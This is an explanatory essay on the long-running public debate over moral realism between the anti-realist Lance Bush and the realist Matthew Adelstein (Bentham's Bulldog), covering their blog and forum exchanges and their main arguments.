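# Lance Bush and Matthew Adelstein (Bentham's Bulldog) on moral realism

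## The two writers, the question and the record of their exchanges

Moral realism is the view that some things are right or wrong, good or bad, whatever anyone believes, feels, wants or values. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs under the name Bentham's Bulldog, defends it. Lance Bush, a psychologist with training in philosophy, rejects it. The two have argued about it in public since at least 2022, mostly in long blog posts and in comments on internet forums. Their dispute belongs to metaethics, the study of what status moral claims have rather than which ones to accept. Both men oppose torture, for example, but they disagree about nearly everything in metaethics.

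### The two writers

Bush studies morality through both philosophy and psychology. He has a master's degree in philosophy and a doctorate in social psychology from Cornell, which he finished between his appearance on Clearer Thinking's *Mapping metaethics (with Lance Bush)* (2023) and his June 2024 interview on Embrace The Void, *Moral Antirealism with Lance Bush*. Most of his research is in folk metaethics, the study of whether people without philosophical training are moral realists and what the answer means for philosophy. He calls himself "intensely skeptical" of the usual methods of both disciplines. This matters to his dispute with Adelstein, who relies heavily on one of those methods, the appeal to intuition. Bush also runs a blog and a YouTube channel under the name Lance Independent, a pun on a technical term that comes up below.

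Adelstein was a second-year philosophy student at the University of Michigan when the political commentator Richard Hanania had him on a podcast. They meant to talk about abortion, but by Hanania's account, Adelstein began by more or less converting him to moral realism. His pen name, Bentham's Bulldog, refers to Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who gave utilitarianism its classic form. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, counting everyone's equally. Adelstein is a utilitarian and accepts even the view's stranger results, such as that a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy ones. He also believes in God, and appeals to God in one of his answers to the worry that evolution shaped our moral beliefs regardless of whether they are true. He writes as omnizoid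 on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and artificial intelligence.

### What they disagree about

Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Debate*, uses the technical term "stance-independent" for anything that does not depend on what anyone thinks or feels about it. Whether ice cream is tasty depends on who is eating it, so someone who dislikes it has made no mistake. A moral realist thinks that the wrongness of torture is stance-independent, so if a whole society approved of torturing infants, the whole society would be in error.

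The definition allows moral facts to depend on what people think or feel. Adelstein's example is a high-school debate round. Who won depends on what the judges thought, but it is an objective fact that a particular person won. Similarly, hitting a baby with a hammer may be wrong because of what it does to the baby, including what the baby feels. A realist denies that the act's wrongness depends on anybody's opinion of the act, whether the attacker's, an onlooker's or a society's.

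Bush uses the same definition but applies it strictly. He thinks that undeserved pain is bad and that pineapple on pizza tastes good, both regardless of other people's attitudes. He considers the first opinion no more realist than the second, since both rest on his own stance. To be a realist about pain, a person would have to think it bad even if neither they nor the one in pain disapproved of it.

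This is why it helps to distinguish two kinds of claim. "Torture is wrong" is a normative claim, meaning one about what is good, bad, right or wrong. "Torture is wrong whatever anyone thinks" adds a metaethical claim about the status of the normative one. Moral anti-realism holds that there are no stance-independent moral facts, so it conflicts only with the metaethical claim. It does not by itself imply that torture, or anything else, is permitted.

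Adelstein lists three ways a moral statement could fail to be stance-independently true, each with its own school of anti-realists. First, it could be neither true nor false, because saying "torture is wrong" is closer to giving a command or cheering for a team than to describing anything. Expressivists start from this idea. Second, it could be false. Error theorists think moral talk aims to describe stance-independent moral facts but that no such facts exist, so claims such as "torture is wrong" are all false, as claims about witches are. Third, it could be true only relative to a stance. Cultural relativists, for example, tie the truth of a moral claim to the standards of a particular culture.

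People are harder to sort into these positions than the list suggests. Richard Chappell, a philosopher and a realist, pointed out in the discussion under the post by Bentham's Bulldog that many modern expressivists will readily say that hitting a baby with a hammer is wrong, whatever anyone thinks of it. On their theory, the whole sentence, including the last clause, expresses an attitude: opposition to hitting babies, regardless of whether anyone approves of it. Realists like to use the sentence as a test, but it does not distinguish them from these expressivists, whose position philosophers call quasi-realism. Bush advised other anti-realists against quasi-realism because he thinks it concedes far too much by accepting that ordinary moral talk has realist features worth saving.

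Another commenter, Derek Shiller, called himself a pretty strong anti-realist but also agreed that slavery really is wrong and that its wrongness does not depend on what people think. Adelstein replied that this sounded a bit like moral naturalism, the form of realism that takes moral facts to be natural facts, such as facts about wellbeing. Shiller declined the label; he thinks the meaning of moral words lies in how people use them and not in anything they stand for. Bush understands Adelstein to be a non-naturalist, a realist who takes moral facts to be their own kind of fact. Adelstein's post supports this reading, since he compares moral facts to facts of logic and denies that everything that exists is physical.

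Bush mainly wants to reject this non-naturalist realism, but his anti-realism extends beyond morality. He calls himself a global normative anti-realist, meaning that he recognizes no stance-independent facts about what anyone should do, want or believe.

### The exchanges

The earliest exchange in the record dates from 2022. Adelstein published a post arguing that we can learn that pleasure is good by attending to what it is like to feel it, and Bush wrote a reply. Adelstein answered in *Two Dogmas of LessWrong*, posted in December 2022. The two dogmas are physicalism about consciousness (the view that consciousness is nothing over and above physical processes) and the rejection of moral realism. He thought most LessWrong users held both with too much confidence. He told readers that most of the essay was crossposted from his blog, so the part on realism also collects the arguments he had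 been making up to then. He begins that part by defending trust in how things seem on careful reflection, then presents cases that he thinks make anti-realism hard to believe.

Bush's two most substantial replies are on his own blog, and both predate his arrival in the forum debate of June 2025. "Bentham's Blunder" is a long critique of an equally long early essay by Adelstein on moral realism. "Moral Realist Quackery" responds to a later, shorter post. At some point Adelstein wrote "Contra Bush on Moral Fetishism". Philosophers use "moral fetishism" to mean caring about doing the right thing as such, instead of caring about the people the act affects. Adelstein linked to that post in 2025 when Shiller said that he would not change his views even if an oracle told him that moral reality approved of baby torture. Bush has similarly said that if there were objective goods, he would not care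 about them.

On 24 June 2025 Adelstein posted about moral realism on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He wanted to start a debate, and Bush described the post as mostly a repost of the piece that "Moral Realist Quackery" had answered. It included a poll where readers could mark on a scale how much they agreed or disagreed that morality is objective. The poll closed after a day by default, and the forum's staff reopened it when a user complained.

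Bush commented about twelve hours after the opening post, chose the strongest level of disagreement, and linked to both of his rebuttals. He then spent several days arguing with other participants. He pressed Aaron Bergman, who thinks some states of the world are objectively better than others, to explain what "goodness" and "more badness" meant. He told Chappell that calling one goal more rational than another sounded to him like calling someone's birthday more rationally warranted. Adelstein replied to Shiller and several others, usually in a few lines, but did not reply under Bush's comment.

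Both men have also argued about realism aloud with other people. Bush has debated it with Michael Huemer, the philosopher whose account of intuition Adelstein builds on. He also discussed it with the philosopher Alex Malpass on his own channel on 25 June 2025, during the forum debate. Bush and Adelstein do not debate each other in these conversations or in the podcast interviews.

### The quarrel over tone and replies

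Part of the 2025 thread was about manners. Michael Dickens, a forum user, said he had not read Bush's rebuttal because the word "quackery" in its title and an opening line about Adelstein being "back at it with bad arguments" suggested that it would not be fair. He advised Bush to skip the insults if he wanted to persuade readers like Dickens. Bush replied within fifteen minutes that he engages with Adelstein's arguments comprehensively and directly, and he invited anyone to point to something unfair in the article. He said that Adelstein is the one who tends to ignore his better critics on this subject or deal with them superficially. He told Chappell that he had already written an extensive rebuttal of these same arguments and that Adelstein had never addressed it.

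Five days later David Moss, another user, partly took Bush's side. Moss prefers and recommends dispassionate argument, but noted that Bush was replying in kind. One of Adelstein's early section headings had described cultural relativism as "Accepted by no One Except Philosophically Illiterate Gender Studies Majors". Bush in effect thanked Moss, admitted that he could have defended himself better, and added that Adelstein repeatedly calls views like Bush's "crazy".

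Adelstein does use harsh language. In *Two Dogmas of LessWrong* he classes anti-realism with doubts about the existence of the external world and speaks of "crazy skepticism". In the 2025 post he calls what anti-realism implies about irrational desires "completely nuts" and the arguments for the view "super lame". Most of this is aimed at a position, while "quackery" comes closer to accusing whoever practices it. But the heading about gender studies majors insults people, and more crudely than anything Dickens objected to. Bush therefore has a fair case that he did not start the harsh tone. Dickens has a fair point too, since the title lost him as a reader.

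The complaint about Adelstein's silence is right about one article but too broad for the whole exchange. Adelstein reposted his piece without mentioning that Bush had already answered it, and he replied to other comments but not to Bush's. Annoyance at that is reasonable. But in 2022 he had gone through an earlier reply of Bush's point by point, and he had written at least one other post with Bush's name in the title. Bush's milder claim, that Adelstein "rarely engages comprehensively", is easier to defend than the suggestion that he ignores his critics.

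The hostility also had limits. When a commenter named Thomas Eliot claimed that Adelstein uses "morally correct" to mean "agrees with my intuitions", Bush corrected him, explaining that Adelstein treats intuitions as a way to learn about moral facts, much as people treat sight as a way to learn about trees. Eliot conceded the point. Bush also said that he reads Adelstein's blog regularly and has seen him argue far better on other subjects.

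### How sure each of them is

Bush said in the 2025 thread that he was more than 99 percent confident in anti-realism and that there are few positions he is surer of. Adelstein's confidence in realism appears to be about 85 percent, based on the 2022 discussion on LessWrong. If that is right, Adelstein, who calls anti-realism crazy, is a good deal less certain of his view than Bush is of his, with odds of roughly six to one compared with Bush's ninety-nine to one or better.

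It is unclear, though, which forms of moral realism Bush's number applies to. He holds that every version is trivial, false or unintelligible, and he does not insist that the naturalist versions are false. If a naturalist says that moral facts are just facts about what raises or lowers wellbeing, Bush agrees that such facts exist and doubts only that calling them moral makes any practical difference. A trivial truth is still true, so David Mathers, who questioned Bush at some length under the post by Bentham's Bulldog, asked how anti-realism can be more than 99 percent likely if some trivial form of realism might well be true. In his next reply, Bush addressed several of Mathers's other questions but not that one. He had partly answered it earlier by saying that he is a pragmatist and that, on his view, a theory's triviality can count toward its falsehood. The more natural reading is that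 the 99 percent applies to the realism he cares about rejecting, which has irreducible "oughts" and reasons that bind people whatever they want.

Adelstein generally objects to numbers like that. In *Two Dogmas of LessWrong* he advises against holding a view with very high confidence when it is popular in one's own circle and a large share of philosophers reject it, and he notes that most philosophers are moral realists. This is unlikely to persuade Bush, who distrusts the methods those philosophers used to reach their opinion.

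## Adelstein's case for moral realism

Adelstein has two main arguments for realism. One is that every way of denying it gives an unbelievable account of claims like "torture is wrong". The other is that some desires are irrational, which he thinks only a realist can explain. Both rely on how things seem when we think about them. In 2025 he moved his defence of this reliance to after the arguments. He also left out two arguments he had made in 2022, one based on the experience of pleasure and the other on his claim that moral views converge on reflection.

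### Trusting how things seem

An intuition here means that a proposition seems true on reflection, before any argument for it. According to Huemer's principle of phenomenal conservatism, if something seems true to you, you have some reason to believe it unless you have grounds for doubt. In *Two Dogmas of LessWrong* Adelstein supports the principle with beliefs that hardly anyone doubts and nobody can check directly, such as that nothing can have a colour without a shape and that the laws of logic would hold in a parallel universe. He thinks we believe these things because they seem true. Likewise, someone who grants that there is evidence both for and against God's existence still has to judge which side is stronger, and Adelstein sees no way to do that without relying on how strong the evidence seems to them.

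Critics worry that the principle is too permissive. The philosopher Peter Markie imagined someone to whom it seems, out of the blue, that a certain walnut tree dates from 24 April 1914. Michael Tooley imagined someone to whom it seems that they should kill everyone outside the one true religion. Adelstein quotes Huemer's answer that real people have plenty of grounds to doubt such appearances, and that some reason to believe a thing may fall well short of enough reason to act on it. But he also offers a narrower principle, "Wise Phenomenal Conservatism", which gives weight only to what seems true to competent observers after careful reflection. Both examples presumably fail that test, but people can disagree about who is competent. Adelstein writes that many anti-realists who lack his intuitions are confused about what moral statements mean, and a rule that lets him discount them on that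 ground is unlikely to persuade them.

He also checks his intuitions for bias, using Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's conditions for when a moral belief needs outside confirmation. A belief needs it, for instance, if the believer has a stake in the matter or is too emotional to judge well. Adelstein answers that justification comes in degrees, so emotion can reduce an intuition's justification without eliminating it. He adds that many of his intuitions involve little emotion. For example, he has no strong feelings about tax fraud, but he thinks tax fraud that lowered total wellbeing would be wrong even if everyone approved of it.

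In 2025 Adelstein dropped the narrower principle and relied on a comparison with sight. When he sees a table, he believes it is there because he has no reason to think he is hallucinating, though he could be. In the same way, it appears to him that torturing babies is wrong. He says he should be surer of this than of the table, since a hallucination seems likelier to him than a mistake about baby torture. Some commenters under his post rejected the comparison because people can measure a table and check with each other that it is there. One asked what anyone could predict from "it is a fact that jaywalking is wrong" that they couldn't predict from "people believe jaywalking is wrong." Measuring also relies on appearances, but on many separate ones that agree. The only obvious check on a moral intuition is more moral judgement. The comparison therefore supports giving intuitions some initial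 trust, but it gives much less support to his claim that he should be surer about baby torture than about the table.

Adelstein also argues that critics of intuition have to rely on it. They point out that people often judge "A and B" more likely than A alone, which is impossible. Adelstein asks how they know it is impossible. A commenter replied that it follows from the mathematics of probability. But people presumably accept the axioms of that mathematics at least partly because they seem right, so Adelstein has a point, though a limited one. Nobody can do without intuitions altogether, but people can still trust their intuitions about logic and distrust those about ethics if they have some reason to treat the two differently.

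### The argument by elimination

Adelstein argues for realism by ruling out three alternatives: that "torture is wrong" is neither true nor false, that it is false, or that it is true only relative to a stance. He has to rule out all three because he defines realism strictly, as requiring moral truths that don't depend on anyone's stance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), all realists hold that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true, but only some add that the facts are independent of human thought.

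Adelstein makes a linguistic argument against the view that moral claims are neither true nor false. Commands and cheers are neither, and they do not fit into sentences where moral claims fit easily. "If murder is wrong, then so is abortion" makes sense, but "if shut the door, then open the window" does not, and neither does "I believe that hurray for the Broncos." Philosophers call the difficulty about "if" the Frege-Geach problem, after Gottlob Frege and Peter Geach. Someone who says "if murder is wrong, then so is abortion" has not condemned murder. Yet "murder is wrong" has to mean the same there as it does on its own, or nobody could combine the two to conclude that abortion is wrong. Anyone who equates saying "murder is wrong" with condemning murder has to explain what the words mean when the speaker is not condemning anything.

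One commenter in 2025 proposed reading "shut the door" as short for "I would prefer it if you shut the door", which fits after "if". But it fits only because it reports the speaker's preference, and so is true or false. The proposal therefore abandons the view it was meant to save. *Contra Bentham's Bulldog on Moral Realism* (2025), a reply on the same forum, objects that the grammar of moral claims no more shows that they are objectively true than gendered nouns show that objects have genders. That is correct, but Adelstein uses the grammar only to show that moral claims are the kind of thing that can be true, which error theorists also accept. His treatment of modern expressivists is a bigger weakness, because they have developed detailed answers to the Frege-Geach problem. He calls such answers "gerrymandered and ad hoc" and compares them to saying that God exists and meaning only that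 there is love in the world, but he does not go through any of them.

Adelstein objects to error theory because its proponents must deny that the Holocaust was immoral, and he thinks any argument for the theory will be less convincing than the claim that it was. The British philosopher G. E. Moore argued similarly against doubts about the external world, saying he was surer that he had hands than of any premise a sceptic could offer. Adelstein's argument is reasonable if people are equally certain of exactly what error theorists deny. Bush thinks people are certain of the normative claim that the Holocaust was wrong, and that realists treat this as certainty about the metaethical claim.

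Adelstein then turns to views on which moral claims are true relative to a stance. He argues that if a culture's approval makes an act right, then Nazis who convinced everyone would have made the Holocaust good, and a reformer who calls her own society immoral contradicts herself. If the speaker's approval makes an act right, then Caligula was right when he called torture good, and Adelstein, who says that we should be utilitarians, doesn't really disagree with Kant, who says that we should not. Adelstein admits that subtler versions of these views exist, but he argues mainly against the simple ones.

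An example about dinosaurs first convinced Adelstein of realism. Long before anyone had moral opinions, dinosaurs tore out each other's throats, and the victims suffered terribly. It seems obvious to Adelstein that this was bad, and nobody's moral opinion can have made it bad at the time. He concludes that we think pain is bad because it is, and that anti-realists get this explanation backwards. The example does count against the view that nothing was bad until somebody judged it to be, but many anti-realists don't hold that view. A person who hates suffering can hate it in dinosaurs too, judging the past by their present standards. The dinosaur also had its own stance, since it didn't want its throat torn out. To show that pain is bad whatever the sufferer's attitude, Adelstein needs cases in which the sufferer doesn't mind the pain. He offers such cases in his other main argument.

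### The argument from irrational desires

In 2022 Adelstein set the argument out like this:

1. If moral realism is not true, then we do not have irrational desires.
2. We do have irrational desires.
3. Therefore, moral realism is true.

By "desires" he means a person's ultimate aims. Nobody makes a mistake by liking chocolate ice cream more than vanilla, but someone who likes chocolate more and picks vanilla for no reason is acting foolishly. The first premise rests on the idea that if an aim can be irrational even when the person knows all the facts and really has that aim, there must be a reason against it that does not come from what the person wants. Such a reason is stance-independent, and Adelstein thinks that if there are stance-independent reasons, there are moral ones.

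He supports the second premise with ten cases. The best known comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A person cares about their own pain in the ordinary way, except that they are indifferent to what will happen to them on future Tuesdays. Given a choice between a pinprick on Monday and hellish agony every Tuesday until the sun burns out, they choose the agony. They know how bad it will be and that they will be the one suffering. When Tuesday comes, they care about the pain as much as anyone would and bitterly regret the choice. By Wednesday they are glad of it again, because the next Tuesday is still in the future. Adelstein allows for hypnosis that makes them believe each Tuesday is a Monday, so that nothing about the day dulls the pain.

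This person has made no factual mistake and has chosen in line with their desires. An anti-realist who judges choices by the chooser's desires therefore seems unable to find any error in the choice, which Adelstein thinks would be the gravest error in human history. A realist can say the choice is mistaken because everyone has a reason to avoid future agony, and the day of the week doesn't weaken that reason.

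An anti-realist might answer that it is irrational to choose what you will regret. Adelstein makes three points in reply. If all reasons come from desires, a person who does not care about future regret has no reason to avoid it. Both choices would also be irrational, since someone who took the pinprick would regret it on every day except Tuesday. And if the person were too stubborn ever to regret the agony, they would still have chosen badly. The second point works only if every regret counts equally. Screaming in agony every Tuesday surely outweighs some annoyance about a pinprick, so an anti-realist could say that choosing the agony frustrates the person's desires overall, when added up over time. It is harder to explain why the person should give any weight now to desires they will only have later.

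The six cases in the 2025 post are mostly more ordinary than the Tuesday case. One person wants to eat a car, knowing that it will hurt and bring no enjoyment. A four-year-old will accept great future agony for a triangular cookie. Others procrastinate, cut themselves, or starve to death to be thin. These cases are easier to imagine but often less useful to Adelstein. Brady, a forum user, pointed out that a procrastinator may have a stronger desire to get the work done, and so a stronger reason to do it, even if realism is false. The Tuesday case is stranger because the person in it must have no present desire that counts against the agony. Bush has a simpler reply to all these cases: he denies that goals can be rational or irrational.

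### Whether anti-realists can keep any reasons

Adelstein returned to the subject in *Reasons and Moral Anti-Realism*, which he wrote shortly after debating AI with the podcaster Liron Shapira. The post probably dates from about 10 February 2026, when Shapira's show, Doom Debates, released one such debate, *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%*. Adelstein had argued in earlier posts that if anti-realism is true, nobody has a reason to want one thing over another. Here he makes the bolder claim that nobody would have a reason to do anything, even to get what they want.

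Anti-realists who believe in reasons usually say that reasons come from desires. Adelstein asks why a person's reasons should come from their own desires and not, say, from their neighbour's. It seems to him that a strong urge to smash your hand against a table gives you no reason to do it. He also does not see how merely deciding to go to Paris could give you a reason to buy the ticket if you have no reason to go.

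Adelstein denies that the connection between reasons and desires is true by definition, so that "you have a reason to do it" just means that it is what you most want to do. He imagines a friend with "an unfortunate predilection for recreational homicide". Telling this friend that he has a reason to stop is a substantive, debatable claim, while telling him that he wants to stop would be plainly false, so the two sentences cannot mean the same thing. Adelstein adds that even if English speakers did use "reason" that way, this fact about a word would not make it wise to do what you want.

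Other anti-realists appeal to what a person would want in the long term or after ideal reflection, which is also the natural reply to the case of future Tuesdays. Adelstein asks why they require people to look after their own future if they do not require them to look after anyone else. Against ideal reflection, he borrows the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's point that a version of you that knew every fact would be a godlike stranger with a brain the size of a galaxy, and it is not clear why you should care what this being wants. What it wanted might also depend on the order in which it learned the facts. Adelstein adds that someone could reflect perfectly and still be indifferent to agony. He gives the example of a patient, screaming in pain, who tells the doctor to treat the pain if it comes from the pancreas but not if it comes from the colon.

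These points are strongest against anti-realists who want to keep ordinary talk of good and bad reasons while tracing it all back to desires, and much weaker against people who are happy to give up such talk. One reader commented under *Reasons and Moral Anti-Realism* that hunger explains why they eat a sandwich, that nothing further obliges them to eat it, and that this is a virtue of their account. Bush is in a similar position. Adelstein can answer such people only by appealing to the intuition that some things are really worth doing, which they say they do not have.

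### From self-interest to morality

The cases so far concern what people have reason to do for their own sake, while morality is largely about how they treat others. In 2022 Adelstein called the step between the two "trivial". He held that a reason that does not depend on desires becomes a moral reason when a requirement of impartiality is added. One way to be impartial is to imagine choosing from behind the veil of ignorance, without knowing which person in society you will be. In 2025 he wrote, slightly more cautiously, that if there are stance-independent reasons, then moral realism is "almost definitely true". He thinks that a person's reason to avoid their own suffering indicates that suffering is bad, and that this badness gives them a moral reason to prevent it.

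The step is not trivial. The philosopher Marcus Arvan, commenting under Adelstein's post, objected that its six cases appear to be about self-interest. An egoist could agree with Adelstein about all six, holding that each person has a reason to avoid their own agony whatever they want, but no reason to care about anyone else's. This view is consistent, though perhaps unpleasant. The veil of ignorance does not refute it, since a person who knows who they are can ask why they should pretend otherwise.

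To close the gap, Adelstein needs to show that pain is bad in general, not only for whoever feels it. Aaron Bergman argued for this in the same discussion. He said that if two worlds differ only in that you have a terrible stomach ache in one of them, that world contains more badness. This is somewhat plausible, because what makes pain worth avoiding seems to be how it feels, and other people's pain presumably feels much the same. If it is arbitrary to ignore agony because it happens on a Tuesday, it also seems arbitrary to ignore it because it happens to a stranger. The egoist can reply that people are connected to their own future selves in a way that they aren't to strangers. Bergman also does not go as far as Adelstein, because he doubts that an objective ranking of worlds adds any "must" or "should".

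The argument therefore needs an extra premise that people can reasonably dispute. This is less of a problem against Bush than against an egoist. Bush denies that there are any stance-independent reasons, so even a purely selfish one would refute his broader anti-realism.

### Disagreement and strangeness

A common argument against realism is that people disagree about morality. Adelstein answers that they also disagree about physics and about whether God exists, and those questions still have objective answers. This is a good reply to the simple version of the argument. A more careful critic would say that physicists can often settle their disputes by experiment, whereas moral disagreement can persist even when people agree on all the other facts. Adelstein knows that stronger versions exist but does not discuss them. In 2022 he referred readers to a paper by David Enoch, a realist philosopher,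 and in 2025 he wrote only that he does not think any of the stronger versions work.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie objected that moral facts would be too strange to believe in. They would have to guide and motivate action by their very nature and somehow depend on natural features of the world. Adelstein replies that many things are unlike anything else, and in 2022 he gave time, space and the laws of physics as examples. He then made a case for hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. He argued that conscious experience is already so odd that if value exists anywhere, we should expect to find it there.

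In 2025 Adelstein left hedonism out and argued that plenty of other facts are non-physical too. One of his examples is that married bachelors are impossible, which was true before there was a physical universe. Another is that believing in square circles because you find them cool is irrational. He also lists God and souls, but these examples will persuade only people who already believe in them. Facts about logic and possibility are better examples, but they do not by themselves direct anyone to do anything, and this directing of action was a large part of what Mackie found strange about moral facts. Facts about what people ought to believe are much closer to moral facts in this respect. The reply is therefore strongest against someone who accepts objective standards for belief but not for action, whereas Bush rejects both.

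### Evolution, mathematics and God

*Morality Isn't Objective* (2025), a response to Adelstein's forum post, begins with evolutionary arguments of the type Sharon Street is well known for. According to these arguments, evolution shaped our moral beliefs by favouring those that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Believing that torture is wrong would have helped them just as much if that belief were false, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if our moral beliefs were true.

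In 2022 Adelstein gave seven replies, nearly all of them about pain. One was that creatures that judge their own experiences accurately are more likely to survive, so evolution should have made us reliable about what pain is like. Only the seventh was about reasoning in general, and in 2025 that became his main answer: "evolution makes us super smart, and then we figure out the moral truths." Knowing that there are infinitely many primes presumably never helped our ancestors reproduce, but people worked it out using evolved abilities. Adelstein thinks that whatever explains this will also explain moral knowledge.

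Adelstein argues that our moral beliefs fit his account better than the anti-realist's. Many people think that strangers on the other side of the world matter as much as people nearby. People also believe that if one thing is better than a second, and the second better than a third, the first must be better than the third. Neither belief seems to help anyone survive. If evolution alone had shaped our moral beliefs, he would expect us to believe in something more like a duty to have many children. The belief about strangers is a fair example. The one about "better than" is weaker, because the same pattern holds for "taller than" and "heavier than", so an anti-realist can attribute it to our general grasp of comparisons.

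Adelstein adds that a consistent story about how we might have gone wrong is not enough. Someone could argue that love does not exist, because people who merely believe they are in love will reproduce just as well. He finds that no more plausible than the story about morality. This reply again relies on how plausible things seem to us, which the evolutionary argument gave us grounds to question.

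The comparison to mathematics also has a problem, which Adelstein discussed in 2022 but not in 2025. The philosopher Hartry Field pointed out that mathematicians' beliefs match the mathematical truths far too well for chance. This match is hard to explain if numbers are abstract objects that cause nothing. *Two Dogmas of LessWrong* includes Enoch's example of Josh, who is right about almost everything in a distant village in Nepal. We assume that he has been there or read about it. Adelstein holds that moral facts cause nothing either, so his realism faces the same puzzle. The comparison to mathematics shows that the problem is not unique to moral realism, but does not solve it.

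One of his answers is that there is little match to explain, since the correct moral theory seems to him to be hedonistic utilitarianism, which is "often wildly unintuitive". This makes the coincidence smaller but weakens his method, because the more often intuition misleads us about what is right, the less we should trust it on whether rightness is objective. His best defence is probably that he trusts intuitions only after careful reflection, though the utilitarian conclusions he has in mind still seem wrong to many careful people.

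By 2025 Adelstein had another explanation of how evolution could have led us to true moral beliefs without a coincidence. If God exists and wants us to know the truth about morality, God could have set up the world so that evolution would lead us to it. Adelstein does not expect this to persuade atheists and does not rest his case on it. He does think it surprising, if there is no God, that we can reason so well about such abstract matters, but he points out that atheists who think they know some mathematics already accept that we can. *Contra Bentham's Bulldog on Moral Realism* gives God a much larger role, holding that moral realism is plausible only if theism is true.

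## Bush's case against moral realism

Bush thinks different kinds of moral realists go wrong in different ways, so he has no single argument against them all. He holds that every version of moral realism is trivial, false or unintelligible. Roughly, he finds the naturalist versions trivial and the non-naturalist ones unintelligible. In the 2025 forum thread he also mentioned "empirical inadequacy" as a problem for some naturalists, such as the philosophers Kim Sterelny and Ben Fraser, who propose a theory of which natural facts are the moral ones. And he thinks moral facts would be redundant, since we can explain everything we observe, and decide what to do, without them.

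### An anti-realist outside the usual schools

Bush, who called his position metaethical quietism on Clearer Thinking, holds none of the three views that Adelstein's argument by elimination is meant to rule out. A quietist about a question thinks it comes from a confusion and goes away once people say clearly what they mean. Bush's example is whether a tree that falls in a forest with nobody there makes a sound. It does if "sound" means vibrations in the air, but not if it means something a listener perceives.

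Bush objects to the three standard schools because each makes a claim about what all moral sentences mean. He says a paper by the philosopher Michael Gill greatly influenced him on this point. Gill suggests that people sometimes talk like realists, sometimes like anti-realists, and sometimes without any definite position. Bush adds that philosophers usually study sentences such as "murder is wrong" without considering who is speaking or in what situation. He compares this to studying violence by examining the phrase "one person punching another".

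Bush pressed the point in the comments under *Two Dogmas of LessWrong*, where he told Adelstein that the list of three was incomplete. Adelstein replied that an anti-realist could mix them, for instance by treating some moral claims as false and others as relative, as long as the three together covered every claim. Bush denied that they do, because a moral claim might have no determinate meaning or might be incoherent. He seems to be right, since Adelstein's argument draws absurd results from each theory of what moral sentences mean, and someone with no such general theory isn't committed to them. But Adelstein can drop the question about language and ask whether torture is wrong regardless of what anyone thinks. Quietism alone doesn't answer that, so Bush needs his other objections.

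### The charge of triviality

Bush's usual example is the naturalist who says that moral facts are facts about wellbeing. He can't think of anything that anybody should do differently on learning this. Facts about wellbeing are useful only to people who want others to do well, he argues, and calling those facts moral doesn't change that. He makes the same objection, "Okay. Now what?", to a proposal he attributes to the researcher Oliver Scott Curry, that moral facts are facts about what promotes cooperation within groups.

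David Mathers, his main questioner in the 2025 thread, pointed out that "red things are red" is trivial but certainly true. Bush agreed that triviality doesn't entail falsehood, but said he could define "God" as the chair over there and then truthfully say that God exists, which would make him a theist only in a trivial sense. Mathers asked whether he was really accusing naturalists of making up their own meanings for moral words. Bush said he wasn't and apologised for being unclear. His claim was that if naturalists are only relabelling facts everyone accepts, their view is trivial in the same way as that definition of God, and if they are doing more, they should say what it is.

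Many naturalists would compare themselves to chemists rather than to the man with the chair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normativity in Metaethics* uses the example of water, which is H2O even though the concept of water is different from the concept of H2O. Similarly, we could discover that badness is painfulness even if "bad" doesn't mean "painful". Bush accepts that such accounts need a separate answer. He replies that they still end up with purely descriptive facts, and that no descriptive fact need have any practical relevance to him.

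That can't be enough by itself, since no fact matters in practice to someone who cares about nothing it affects. The fact that smoking causes cancer is no use to someone who doesn't mind getting cancer. Bush's stronger point is about the word "moral". If you already know that a policy will make people miserable, being told that wrongness consists of misery doesn't seem to give you a further reason to oppose it. It might help someone who wants to do whatever is right but isn't sure what that is. Bush says he is not such a person and doesn't see why the discovery would make a difference to anyone else. But many people do seem to be that kind of person at least some of the time, so he probably overstates how little a naturalist could teach them.

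*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a response to the philosopher Timothy Williamson, makes a similar complaint. It grants Williamson that realism is "cheap", because standard metaphysics easily supplies normative properties, but adds that many self-described realists wanted something more. It holds that the remaining problem concerns action, not truth. Bush likewise says that naturalists "miss the point" when they leave out the authority that moral facts were supposed to have over us.

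Mathers also objected that some respected philosophers think much of mathematics is analytic, meaning true because of what its terms mean, but nobody concludes that mathematics isn't worth bothering with. Bush answered that he sees mathematics as a useful social construction. Many things would be hard to do without it, whereas he struggles to see what would change if the naturalist's moral facts didn't exist. If people designed a moral system for some purpose, as he thinks they did with mathematics, he might not call it trivial, but he would be an anti-realist about it. This is a good reply, and he doesn't need the controversial claim that people constructed mathematics, because mathematics is useful on anyone's view of what it is.

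### Whether moral facts would change what anyone does

Another forum user suggested that anti-realists, who can't appeal to moral facts, are left with threats and manipulation to change someone's mind. Bush replied that people nearly always persuade each other by appealing to what the other person already values. A shopkeeper facing an armed robber can mention the security cameras and the police on their way, without understanding the robber's values better than the robber does. A realist who proves that robbery is wrong still has to hope that the robber cares. Bush says he wouldn't care, so realists only have "more steps" to get through.

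Bush may underestimate how much some people want to do what is objectively right. He also pointed out in the same discussion that an advantage in persuasion wouldn't make either view true. Similarly, he argues that moral facts are redundant in deliberation. If they make no difference to his decisions, he has a reason to ignore them, but only weak evidence that they don't exist.

### The charge of unintelligibility

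Non-naturalists do claim that moral facts have the authority Bush finds missing in naturalism. They think a person can have a reason to do something regardless of what that person cares about, and that this fact can't be reduced to psychological, social or biological facts. Philosophers call this irreducible normativity. Bush says nobody has given him a satisfactory account of what it means. "You have a reason to stop" is clear enough if it means that stopping would get you something you want. Non-naturalists mean something more, but Bush says that when asked what, they may answer only that you have a reason, full stop.

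In his 2022 reply to Adelstein's post about pleasure, Bush wrote that hedonism, understood as a realist claim, is "literally unintelligible". In 2025 he said, a little more cautiously, that notions such as external reasons "may not even be intelligible". He knows this objection is unusual and says he almost never sees anyone else working in metaethics argue that realism is incoherent.

Adelstein gave three answers in *Two Dogmas of LessWrong*. First, most people have an intuitive sense of what it means to call something wrong, and knowing how the word is used helps more than a dictionary definition. Second, hardly anything has a satisfactory definition. Philosophers have never agreed on one for knowledge, but we don't conclude that nobody knows anything. Third, he defined morality as being about what we would aim at if we were fully rational and impartial.

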